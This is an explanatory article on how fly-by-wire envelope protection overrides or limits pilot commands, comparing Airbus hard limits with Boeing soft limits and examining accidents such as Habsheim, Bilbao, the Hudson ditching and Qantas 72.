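# Pilot authority and automatic intervention in fly-by-wire aircraft: override, trust and the limits of safety filters

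## How a flight control system can change what the pilot commands

Envelope protection is software that keeps an aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. The software changes nothing when the aircraft is far from any limit. Close to a stall, an overload or the ground, it may warn the pilot, make the controls heavier, hold back part of a command, or fly a manoeuvre the pilot did not command. The pilot and the software can disagree near such a limit, which raises the questions of who decides and what the pilot does next.

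The flight crew is ultimately responsible for operating the airplane, according to *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration. But authority, meaning how far a pilot or a system can determine what the control surfaces do, may lie with the computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) states that the Airbus A330's flight control computers have full authority over the flight path in their normal mode. An A330 crew is therefore responsible for an aircraft whose computers can, in some conditions, move the elevator contrary to the pilot's stick input.

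### Angle of attack, stall and load factor

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, which is the angle between the fuselage and the horizon. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level has a high angle of attack. An A330's angle of attack is about 2 to 3 degrees in cruise and normally stays below 10.

In Airbus' *Safety First* (2011), Jacques Rosay, then the company's chief test pilot, explains how the angle of attack affects lift. Lift equals ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. The coefficient rises with the angle of attack up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the wing and lift falls, which is called a stall. A pilot can end a stall only by reducing the angle of attack.

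More engine power is a poor substitute. Rosay describes an exercise in an A340-600 with its protections off. The crew slows the aircraft at low altitude until the stall warning sounds, then immediately selects full thrust and keeps pulling back to hold altitude. With flaps retracted, the engines take 20 seconds to reach full thrust, and by then the aircraft has stalled.

Load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 g in steady level flight, and a 2 g pull-up doubles the load on the wings. A pilot raises the load factor by raising the angle of attack, and the effect of a hard pull depends on speed. A slow aircraft stalls before the structure is in danger, while a fast one can overload its structure before it stalls. Envelope protection therefore has to guard against both stalling and structural overload.

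### From the stick to the elevator

In older aircraft, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, points out that nothing in that linkage prevents a stall or an overspeed. Fly-by-wire replaces the linkage with computers, which read the pilot's inputs and move the surfaces by electrical signal. Airbus brought digital fly-by-wire to its airliners with the A320 in 1988, and the Boeing 777 and 787 and the Embraer E-Jets also use it.

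When an A330 pilot pulls the sidestick back, the signal goes to the flight control computers, three primary and two secondary. In normal flight, they treat the pull as a command for load factor rather than for a particular elevator angle. A centred stick commands 1 g, and pulling it back commands more.

One primary computer, the master, combines this demand with data on airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. Three small vanes on the forward fuselage measure the angle of attack by lining up with the airflow. Each vane feeds its own air data unit, and the primary computers compare the three results 25 times a second. According to the ATSB, if one value differs too much from the median for more than a second, the computers reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight without alerting the crew.

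The master computer then calculates an elevator position. If the pull would take the wing past its permitted angle of attack, the computer commands less elevator than the pull alone would produce. Hydraulic actuators raise the elevator, the tail goes down, the nose comes up, and lift increases. Sensors measure the elevator's actual position, and a separate monitoring channel compares this with the position it has calculated. If the two differ for long enough, another computer takes over the elevator.

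The A330's software can reduce a pilot's nose-up command based on the angle of attack, which the aircraft, like most others, does not display to its pilots.

### From a warning to an automatic manoeuvre

The mildest intervention is a warning. It may be a voice, a light or a stick shaker, which rattles the control column. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) also counts the natural buffeting of the airframe as a stall warning. American rules require urgent alerts to reach the crew through at least two senses (FAA, 2022). The pilot still commands the control surfaces and can disregard a warning without having to override anything.

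A flight control system can add stick force as the aircraft nears a limit, making the column harder to pull. The pilot overrides it by pulling harder. A stick pusher is a cruder version of this. Near a stall, it automatically applies nose-down elevator and the column moves forward, but the pilot can still overpower it with a determined pull.

A soft limit adds resistance to the controls at a fixed boundary. On the Boeing 777, motors behind the controls increase the back pressure once the aircraft reaches a set bank angle, speed or margin above the stall. The magazine Airways describes "soft stops" with visual and aural alerts, which a pilot can push through in an emergency, even beyond the aircraft's design limits. According to SKYbrary, Boeing's stated aim is to inform the pilot without removing the option of exceeding the limit. The cockpit also has a switch that disconnects the primary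 flight computers.

A hard limit is one that the pilot cannot exceed with the normal controls while the protection is active. In a normally functioning A330, full back stick takes the wing to a maximum angle of attack just short of the stall and holds it there. The sidestick travels to its stop against its usual spring, so the pilot notices the limit when the aircraft stops responding. Other hard limits keep pitch between 30 degrees nose-up and 15 degrees nose-down, and bank within 67 degrees, where a level turn requires a load factor of about 2.6. If the pilot releases the stick at a steep bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees.

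A pilot cannot override a hard limit by applying more force to the stick. To remove the limit, the crew has to change how the whole system works, for example by switching off two of the three air data units. Airbus and Boeing have disagreed for decades about whether this is good design.

An automatic recovery manoeuvre replaces the pilot's command. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter predicts the path a recovery would follow. When that path, plus a safety margin, touches the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot feels a violent manoeuvre he or she did not start and sees a notice on the head-up display. Even so, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists among the design requirements that the pilot be able to interrupt the manoeuvre and to turn the system off.

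A stronger intervention is therefore not necessarily harder to override. Auto GCAS takes full control of the aircraft for a few seconds, but the pilot can override it. The Airbus limit blocks only the last part of a pull on the stick, yet the pilot has no quick way to override it.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

Hard limits work only while the computers have good data and working equipment. A control law is the rule the computers use to turn stick movement into surface movement, and Airbus aircraft have three main ones. Normal law includes every protection. After certain failures the aircraft drops to alternate law, which has two versions that lose different sets of protections. After more serious failures it drops to direct law, where the surfaces move in proportion to the stick and no protection remains. SKYbrary lists the losses on the A330 roughly as follows.

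| Limit | Normal law | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Protected | Protected | Protected | None |
| Angle of attack | Held below the stall | Nose-down tendency at low speed, stall warning | The same, or the warning alone after some failures | Stall warning alone |
| Bank | 67° at most | 67° at most | None | None |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | None | None | None |
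| Overspeed | Automatic nose-up order | Altered form | Altered form, or none | None |

The row for angle of attack matters most in an emergency. In alternate law, the nose-down tendency depends on airspeed and the pilot can overcome it by pulling back on the stick, so the hard limit of normal law becomes a soft one at best. Full back stick, which is safe in normal law, can then stall the aircraft. Rosay advises that in alternate and direct law the pilot has to provide the stall protection, guided by the stall warning or strong buffeting. He adds that conventional aircraft are, in effect, always in direct law.

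Sources differ on how easily an aircraft loses normal law. Airbus states that the protections survive any single system failure and can be lost only after certain multiple failures. SKYbrary lists several single faults that can trigger alternate law, including one faulty elevator or one faulty air data unit. The two may count failures differently or describe different aircraft models. Direct law requires more extensive failures, such as the loss of all three primary computers or faults in both elevators. Boeing's 777 has a similar series of modes, including a secondary mode that removes envelope protection and the autopilot.

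Aircraft with envelope protection have a good safety record. Airbus reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of these airliners, but Airbus sells them, and they are also newer in many other ways. The FAA also finds fewer stall accidents and incidents in protected aircraft. Those that still occur typically happen after the protections have failed, so the pilot has to recover in a degraded control law.

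### Two kinds of safety filter

Control engineers treat these systems as cases of a more general design called run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a human pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, issues commands. A safety filter checks each command and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. Hobbs and colleagues value this design because engineers can verify a simple filter thoroughly even when the primary controller is too complex to verify.

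The filter should treat a state as safe only if some available action can keep the vehicle within its safety limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because it cannot brake in time.

A switching filter applies this test to a backup manoeuvre prepared in advance. At each moment it predicts where the pilot's command would take the aircraft one step later, and checks whether the backup would still work from there. If it would, the filter lets the command through; otherwise it flies the backup instead. Auto GCAS works this way, and holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A filter that returns control as soon as the test is passed can switch rapidly between the pilot's commands and the backup.

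A smallest-correction filter works out which commands would keep the aircraft safe and picks the one closest to what the pilot asked for. It passes a gentle pull unchanged and slightly trims one that is slightly excessive, so there is no single moment when it takes over. This makes the transitions smoother but requires more computation. Airbus's cap on angle of attack feels much like this to the pilot, although Airbus's *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes engineers setting its thresholds through flight tests.

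Both kinds rely on a model of the aircraft and on measurements of its state. Hobbs and colleagues say that the guarantee fails when the real aircraft differs enough from the model. Bad sensor data can also make it fail.

### Unwanted interventions, startle, surprise and trust

A false activation is an intervention triggered by wrong data or a fault. For example, a damaged vane might report a very high angle of attack in level flight, causing the software to push the nose down. A nuisance activation is based on correct data but happens when the pilot already has the situation under control, as when a recovery system pulls up just as a pilot flying low towards a ridge begins a planned climb over it. Usage varies, and Hobbs and colleagues use "false alarm" for any activation when no danger is imminent, but the distinction is useful because false activations call for better sensors and nuisance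 activations for better timing. Both kinds reduce pilots' trust in the system. The FAA warns that frequent false or nuisance alerts add to the crew's workload and may lead the crew to ignore a real one.

Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden stimulus. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, give the example of flinching at the bang of a lightning strike. The reflex comes within about a tenth of a second, and a stress response can follow if the threat persists. Surprise is slower and occurs when events do not fit a person's understanding, as when a flight display goes black for no apparent reason. A false stall warning can cause startle and surprise at once.

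Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. In a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. As they flew, they heard spoken digits and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Pilots who reported more startle responded more slowly, but reported surprise had no significant link to response speed. The result is a reason to take sudden alarms seriously, but it is weak evidence that surprise doesn't matter, because the pilots rated their own reactions afterwards and sorting digits is very different from working out why an aircraft isn't doing what the pilot commands.

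Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. It is hard to achieve because people tend to assume at first that machines are perfect, then lose confidence quickly after an error. Airbus asks a lot of its crews in this respect. In normal law, a pilot who needs the tightest possible escape manoeuvre should pull the stick fully back and rely on the protection. But if a stall warning sounds, the pilot must immediately begin a stall recovery, because the protection may no longer be available.

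## Airbus's hard limits, Boeing's soft limits, and three landings at the limit

The full back stick that Airbus recommends in normal law could stall or overload the wing on an older airliner. It could do the same on Boeing's 777, because Boeing let the pilot exceed every limit. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain, flew both designs with colleagues from the Air Line Pilots Association, a US pilots' union. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, Rogers (1999) reports the results and argues that the pilot must always be able to override the limits.

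### What each design permits

Airbus uses much the same pattern of limits across its fly-by-wire family. In the table below, the angles of attack are for the A320, and the other Airbus figures are those Rogers gives for the A330-200. The A320 has the same upper limit of 2.5 g.

| Quantity | Airbus, normal law | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps in | +2.5 g to −1 g | No fixed limit; the column gets heavier |
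| Load factor, flaps out | +2.0 g to 0 g | No fixed limit; the column gets heavier |
| Bank | 67° | Added resistance past a set angle, which the pilot can overcome |
| Pitch | 30° up, 15° down | No fixed limit; a display marks where the stick shaker will start |
| Angle of attack | 15° with full flap, 17.5° one setting less | Stick shaker and heavy column, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Speed | Full forward stick settles 16 knots, or Mach 0.04, above the maximum operating speed | Warnings and added resistance, which the pilot can overcome |

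The A320 limits angle of attack in two stages, according to *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC. With full flap, the stick commands load factor until the angle of attack reaches 12 degrees. Beyond that, it commands the angle of attack itself, up to 15 degrees with the stick fully back. At the next flap setting, the two angles are 14.5 and 17.5 degrees. A separate function applies take-off thrust at a high angle of attack, but not within 100 feet of the ground.

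When the 777 passes 2.5 g, the pilot feels a heavier column but gets no warning sound or light, and under some loadings the aircraft can exceed 4 g. Rogers also cites unpublished research by Boeing and the flight research company Calspan suggesting that increasing resistance works poorly on a controller that moves only a short distance. If so, Airbus may have had little choice but to use hard limits once it had chosen a small sidestick. Later simulator experiments with force feedback examined this question.

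### The case for hard limits

Airliners carry a system that warns the crew of approaching terrain, usually between 5 and 60 seconds before impact. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot then selects full thrust, raises the nose at about 3 degrees per second to a pitch of 15 to 20 degrees, and holds it there unless the stick shaker starts. The slow rate guards against a stall or an overload, but it is hard to maintain because the cockpit has no display of pitch rate and the control forces change with speed and thrust.

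Pilots can lose a lot of height this way. American Airlines 965, an aircraft with conventional controls, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Rogers quotes the accident report's estimate that the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact if the crew had held it exactly at the angle where the stick shaker starts. He counts Cali as an accident in which fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

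On an Airbus, the pilot selects full thrust and pulls the stick to its stop. The computers find the best angle of attack or load factor and retract the speed brakes, the wing panels that add drag. On the 777 that Rogers flew, the pilot had to retract the speed brakes and use the pitch display to judge how hard to pull.

The union's pilots compared the techniques on an A330-200 at Toulouse and a 777-300 at Seattle, after practising in engineering simulators. They descended at 1,500 feet per minute at a safe altitude, then pulled up, once at a moderate rate and once hard. The table shows matched pairs of runs. Rogers's text and summary table give different values for the height the A330 lost with landing flaps, so both appear.

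| Aircraft, configuration, speed | Pitch rate | Load factor | Height lost | Time below starting height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, about 145 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.38 g | 75 or 82 ft | 7.8 s |
| The same, full back stick | 6.0°/s | 1.44 g | 35 or 52 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps in, 250 knots | 3.2°/s | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| The same, full back stick | 5.5°/s | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
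| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | 4.0°/s | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| The same, hard pull | 7.6°/s | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps in, 300 knots | 3.5°/s | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| The same, hard pull | 6.0°/s | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

Full back stick helped the A330 gain height. When the gently flown aircraft had climbed back to its starting height, the one flown with full back stick was 115 feet higher at approach speed and 172 feet higher at 250 knots. The pilots needed no special training to use full back stick.

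Pulling hard helped less reliably in the 777. With landing flaps, the aircraft initially lost more height in a hard pull than in a moderate one, although the simulator had predicted an improvement. In one run the pilot pulled to 30 degrees nose-up and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained about 900 feet and then stopped climbing, at 105 knots and full thrust. In the 777 simulator, hard pulls overshot the target pitch and led to oscillations.

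The figures come from a handful of runs by pilots without a type rating on either aircraft, and the 777 weighed about 100,000 pounds more than the A330 and flew the flaps-in test 50 knots faster. They are good evidence about technique within each type, but not about which type escapes terrain better. Rogers's committee saw no distinct advantage for either aircraft in raw performance, though pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the A330. No run reached 2.5 g, so the runs did not test the limit that the two sides argue about.

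Rogers also found that no US operator of these Airbus aircraft was using the full-back-stick procedure at the time, because none thought it prudent. Their crews used the gentler pull designed for conventional aircraft, which lost them most of the benefit of the hard limits. United Airlines changed its procedure after the tests.

John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington, told the journalist David Evans that few airline pilots experience anything near 2.5 g, even in training, so a design should not count on them to fly well under such loads (Evans 1999, in *Safety in Avionics*). He compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop a vehicle better than a person varying the brake pressure. Rogers replied that pilots can switch the anti-skid off.

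### The case for soft limits

The 2.5 g limit is a design load, and the structure has to carry 1.5 times that, or 3.75 g, before it fails. At a given speed, the radius of a pull-up is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the load factor, so going from 2.5 to 3.75 g cuts the radius, and roughly the height lost in a shallow dive, by 45%. A pilot who would hit a mountain at 2.5 g but could clear it with a tighter pull-up would rather damage the aircraft than crash.

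Rogers tried to show that a lightly loaded aircraft has an even larger strength reserve. The wings of an A320 weighing 169,750 pounds at take-off carry 424,375 pounds at 2.5 g, and 636,562 pounds with the 50% margin. Dividing the larger load by a weight of 130,000 pounds late in the flight gives 4.9 g. But he concedes that the engineering is incomplete. The rules require only the 3.8 g, at every fuel load, and an Airbus engineering executive told him that no analysis supported the higher figure.

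Rogers's better evidence is a simulated upset in a Boeing 727, which has conventional controls. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet during the recovery, which peaked at 3.5 to 4 g and ended less than 5,000 feet above the ground. He judges that a 2.5 g limit would have made the loss of height significantly greater. This is a real disadvantage of the limit, but only in a fast, steep dive, because a slow aircraft stalls before it reaches 2.5 g.

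The other half of the argument is that designers fail to foresee some situations. Rogers's example is the F-16, whose original software had hard limits. The engineers had not predicted a deep stall that pilots later encountered, and the limits left too little control to recover, so the pilot had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. An A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993 had a related problem. It aquaplaned on a wet runway with too little weight on its wheels to satisfy the software's test for being on the ground, so the software kept reverse thrust locked out while the aircraft was running out of runway. Rogers also worried about faulty angle-of-attack sensors, which later caused serious incidents on Airbus aircraft.

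His preferred design would keep hard limits but let the pilot raise them. Pulling fully back would give the best protected performance, and pressing a button would give more. In the version Evans reports, one press on the sidestick would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Lauber objected that the extra half-g could stall an aircraft already on the edge of a stall, and that there was no data on which to base training for the button. The first objection holds only if the override also loosens the limit on angle of attack. The second is harder to answer, since a pilot would use the button perhaps once in a career, with only seconds to act.

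The union's pilots still preferred soft limits after flying both aircraft. Rogers calls this preference a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations no designer has imagined.

### China Airlines 006

Both men discuss an accident on 19 February 1985. A China Airlines Boeing 747SP, which had conventional controls, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine failed. The autopilot held the wings level against the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its authority and disconnected. The aircraft rolled right and fell about six miles in two minutes. By Evans's account, the crew regained control at 9,000 feet and landed at San Francisco. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* records peaks of 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, with 24 people injured, two seriously.

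The accident shows that an airliner can survive about twice its design load, but it is weaker evidence that the pilots needed that load. The highest load came about 10,000 feet above the height at which they regained control, so they were not pulling up at the last moment to avoid the ocean. The loads also tore off the whole left elevator and three quarters of the right one. Pilots need the elevators to raise the nose, so a little more damage could have made recovery impossible.

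Lauber answers that an Airbus A340 would not have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold as the speed fell and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. That seems plausible in this case, but nobody tested it, and the argument doesn't cover upsets that start some other way, such as in the wake of another aircraft. China Airlines 006 therefore does little to settle the dispute.

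### Habsheim, 1988

The A320's first fatal accident happened during a low flypast at an air show. On 26 June 1988 an Air France crew flew a two-day-old aircraft carrying 130 passengers over the small airfield of Mulhouse-Habsheim. The captain planned to pass at 100 feet with the wheels and flaps down, at the maximum angle of attack, with the automatic thrust function switched off. The *Final Report* by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

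The aircraft sank through 100 feet at 151 knots with its engines at idle, and levelled off at about 30 feet. The trees beyond the runway were about 40 feet high. The captain held the stick 6 to 7 degrees back as the speed fell to 122 knots, then pushed the thrust levers fully forward roughly five seconds before the aircraft touched the trees. A second later the angle of attack reached 14.5 degrees and the protection law took over. The captain pulled the stick to 13 degrees and then to its stop during about the last two seconds. The angle of attack reached about 15 degrees, short of the 17.5 degrees that the law would eventually have allowed. The aircraft settled into the forest and caught fire, and three passengers died.

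The investigators calculated that an earlier or faster pull could have taken the angle of attack past 15 degrees, but would also have added drag. Without an earlier application of power, the aircraft would still have hit the trees.

The crew had complained about the engines but never about the flight controls. Recordings from three independent sources showed the engines speeding up as soon as the captain called for power. They reached a fan speed of 83 to 84% after about five seconds, and the certification rules allow eight seconds to reach climb thrust. The aircraft's response to the stick matched simulator and flight tests. The commission found nothing in the control laws likely to cause handling difficulties. According to the accident archive BAAA, the commission listed four probable causes: the very low height, the slow and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of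 power.

Soft limits would not have saved this flight. The aircraft lacked speed and thrust, and a pilot free to pull harder would only have brought it closer to a stall at 30 feet. Habsheim suggests that a protection can create risk before it intervenes, because pilots who trust it may plan more dangerous flights. A plan to fly passengers past a crowd at the maximum angle of attack makes sense only to someone confident that the aircraft will not stall. The protection prevented a stall, but it could not get the aircraft over the trees.

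### Bilbao, 2001

Iberia flight 1456 is the clearest case of an A320 protection hindering the pilots while working on correct data. On the night of 7 February 2001, the aircraft was landing at Bilbao with full flap, in gusts coming off the mountains to the south. A pilot with 423 flying hours was flying under a captain's supervision. In the last few seconds, the aircraft met an updraught, a downdraught and another updraught while the tailwind increased. Both pilots pulled back to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing, but the nose didn't rise.

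The A320's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, and the computers add their movements together. The sum soon passed 10 degrees of nose-up stick. CIAIAC explains why that mattered. The software on this aircraft, a version called L80, compared the 12-degree threshold with an anticipated angle of attack and not with the current one:

α anticipated = α + f × dα/dt

Here dα/dt is how fast the angle is rising, in degrees per second. The factor f is 0 with the stick less than 5 degrees back, 1 with it more than 10 degrees back, and rises linearly in between. The designers added the term so that the protection would start earlier when a pilot manoeuvred violently. For example, with the stick more than 10 degrees back, a true angle of 9 degrees rising at 4 degrees per second counts as 13 degrees and triggers the protection.

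At Bilbao, a gust quickly raised the angle of attack while both pilots were pulling back on their sidesticks. The true angle never exceeded 10 degrees, at least 5 degrees below the maximum for that flap setting. It rose at an average of 3 or 4 degrees per second during the critical second, and CIAIAC infers that the rate briefly spiked higher and triggered the protection.

Two further features made things worse. To cancel the protection, a pilot had to push the stick forward by 8 degrees for a fifth of a second or by half a degree for half a second, which no pilot trying to flare would do. The law also lowered the nose whenever the speed fell, to damp slow exchanges of speed and height, and the growing tailwind was reducing the speed. The elevator moved no more than 3 degrees and the pitch stayed under 2 degrees. The captain selected full thrust below 50 feet, too late to stop the descent.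 The aircraft hit the runway at 1,200 feet per minute with a peak load of 4.75 g, and the nose gear collapsed. One passenger was seriously injured in the evacuation, and the airframe was beyond economic repair.

CIAIAC concluded that the protection caused the accident by activating under a combination of gusts, wind shear and simultaneous stick inputs that the designers had not considered. The evidence is unusually strong because Airbus calculated the winds from the flight recorder and fed them into a simulation with the pilots' stick movements, and the simulated aircraft behaved like the real one. Older software without the anticipation term did not reproduce the accident. CIAIAC adds that the protection would probably have stayed off if just one pilot had pulled back on the stick.

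Airbus first told crews expecting gusts to use less flap and more speed, and to go around if a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. Its next software version, L81, removed the anticipation term on the A320 and made the protection easier to cancel below 200 feet. All A320-family aircraft had to have the new version before December 2002. Flight International noted that this was the second time Airbus had modified the law. CIAIAC also lists an earlier landing, in Canada in 1999, again in gusts at night, in which the same protection activated incorrectly and prevented a gentle flare.

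Bilbao supports Rogers on one point. The wing could have produced more lift and both pilots commanded it, but the software blocked them because of a situation its designers had not foreseen. A limit that the pilots could override by pulling harder might have let them flare. An override button is a less convincing remedy, because they would have had about five seconds to recognise the cause and find the button. Airbus corrected the logic that triggered the intervention but kept the hard limit.

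### The Hudson, 2009

On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549 lost almost all thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of Canada geese near New York. The captain glided the A320 onto the Hudson River with the flaps at their second setting, and all 155 people aboard survived. He was slow on the final approach. As he pulled back to flare, the angle-of-attack protection limited how far the nose rose, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a review of the accident. The angle of attack increased from about 8 to 13 degrees by touchdown, at roughly 125 knots.

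Thirteen degrees is below the 15 at which an A320 with that flap setting would normally add thrust automatically, so the wing probably had not reached its maximum permitted angle of attack. A plausible reason is that the flight controls acted to lower the nose as speed fell, as they did at Bilbao, since an aircraft without engine thrust loses speed as soon as its pilot tries to flare.

The NTSB, the US accident investigator, did not list the protection among the causes. It listed the captain's difficulty in holding his intended speed as a contributor to the fuselage damage, and attributed that difficulty to the overload of the emergency. It also criticised the FAA for approving the aircraft for ditching without checking whether pilots could meet the assumed touchdown conditions without engine thrust. It separately found that the protection may weaken a pilot's stick inputs and that training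 should explain this. It therefore recommended ground-school lessons on the effect, but no change to the software.

The same design both helped and hindered here. A softer touchdown might have reduced the damage to the fuselage, which flooded at the back. But the captain was busy and flying slowly, close to the water, and he could pull back on the stick without having to judge how near the wing was to stalling. A slightly harder landing seems acceptable if it removes the risk of a stall, provided the pilot knows about this trade-off beforehand.

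Accident reports are also a biased sample, because a protection that works without incident leaves little to investigate. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) is one exception. It covers an Air France A321 approaching Paris in 2012, whose speed fell unnoticed until the protection activated. The aircraft was not damaged. Habsheim, Bilbao and the Hudson were also all slow flights, so they test the limit on angle of attack but don't show whether a pilot will ever need more than 2.5 g.

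### What the regulator requires

The FAA wrote its general handling rules for conventional controls. It approves aircraft with hard limits under special conditions, which are extra rules for an aircraft type with an unusual feature. These require envelope protection to begin smoothly, in a way that suits the phase of flight and the manoeuvre. The protection must also not conflict with the pilot's ability to change the flight path, speed or attitude as needed.

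Airbus appears to have met the demand for smoothness early. When members of the Habsheim commission flew the A320 close to the runway, they felt no change as the angle-of-attack law took over. However, a pilot who feels no change may not realise that the stick now commands angle of attack. It is harder to ensure that the protection never conflicts with a necessary manoeuvre. The A320 had been in airline service for almost 13 years when the protection blocked a flare, a routine part of landing, at Bilbao.

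## Protection acting on false data: Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829

The protection that blocked the flare at Bilbao was reacting to a real gust. On two later Airbus flights, the computers lowered the nose because of false angle-of-attack data, although the wing was far from stalling. The pilots of Qantas flight 72 lost all pitch control for about two seconds, and again less than three minutes later. The pilots of Lufthansa flight 1829 could still hold the nose up, but only by keeping the sidestick well back for almost an hour.

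Engineers use the term "voting" for comparing the readings of three angle-of-attack sensors. Voting is safer than acting on a single sensor, as Boeing's original 737 MAX software did, but it depends on assumptions about how sensors fail.

### How one faulty unit got through the vote

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people aboard, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear weather when one of its three air data units began sending false values along with correct ones. The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. Some of the resulting readings, which the unit marked as valid, gave the angle of attack as 50.6 degrees when it was about 2.

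For most quantities, the A330's computers used the median of the three units' values. One wild value cannot move the median outside the range of the two good ones. Angle of attack was an exception because of the sensors' positions. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the median wrong too. The designers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and kept sensor 3 for comparison.

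A single extreme reading can greatly distort an average, so Airbus added safeguards. The computers limited how fast the averaged value could change. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. As usual, they also rejected any unit whose value stayed wrong for more than a second.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers went back to the average of the current readings, and for that one sample they applied neither the rate limit nor the comparison with the median. This was reasonable for the faults the designers had in mind, because a brief spike would be over by then and the computers would already have rejected a sensor with a lasting fault. But if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first, it entered the average unchecked. The table shows the sequence Airbus used in its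 simulation of the first pitch-down.

| Time from start of first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| 0 s | False spike, under 1 s long | About 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | About 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| About 1.6 s | Back to normal | About 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

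The rate limit was meant to keep out sudden false values, but it made things worse once 26 degrees was in the system, because it allowed the value to fall only slowly.

Two functions responded to the false angle. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A second function, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees, for a total of 10 of the 15 degrees available.

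A bigger error might have done less harm, because the computers drop to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection, if the angle they are using goes above 30 degrees. A spike of about 58 degrees would have pushed the average above that limit. The actual spike produced a value that was absurd for an airliner in cruise but still within the range the software accepted.

### Two pitch-downs

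The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began, and the captain took manual control. Within five seconds, caution messages started to appear, along with brief, contradictory stall and overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the display on the other side of the cockpit. The crew tried the second autopilot for 15 seconds and then disconnected it. None of the messages indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain asked the second officer to call the first officer back from a rest break.

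The second officer was making that call, two minutes after the trouble started, when the aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. The vertical load reached −0.8 g near the middle of the aircraft and probably went beyond −1.2 g at the back of the cabin, enough to throw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling.

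Airbus calculated that the two functions stayed active for 1.8 seconds and that the captain's stick had no influence on pitch during that time. His actions did not end the intervention, which stopped when the angle in the computers fell back below the threshold.

The nose dropped again 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first drop, while the crew was working through the messages. It reached 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. To reproduce this pitch-down, Airbus had to simulate at least four spikes in succession.

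At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seatbelts fastened. They and the people who were standing fared much worse than those wearing seatbelts.

The flight control computers detected a fault but attributed it to themselves rather than to the data they were receiving. The command and monitoring channels in each primary computer read the sensors at slightly different moments, so during the spikes they gave different elevator positions. The system treated this mismatch as a fault in the computer itself and handed its work to another one, which was receiving the same bad data. By the end of the second pitch-down, the computers had registered so many faults that none could run normal law, and the aircraft dropped to alternate law and lost its angle-of-attack protection as a side effect. Meanwhile, the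 crew had followed a displayed instruction to switch one of the computers off and on again, which returned it to service without fixing the cause.

### Flying an aircraft the crew no longer trusted

After the second pitch-down, messages scrolled up the display faster than the crew could clear them, and they eventually concluded that the display was giving them no useful information. Chimes and false warnings of stall and overspeed continued until landing. The crew could not silence them and called them a significant source of distraction.

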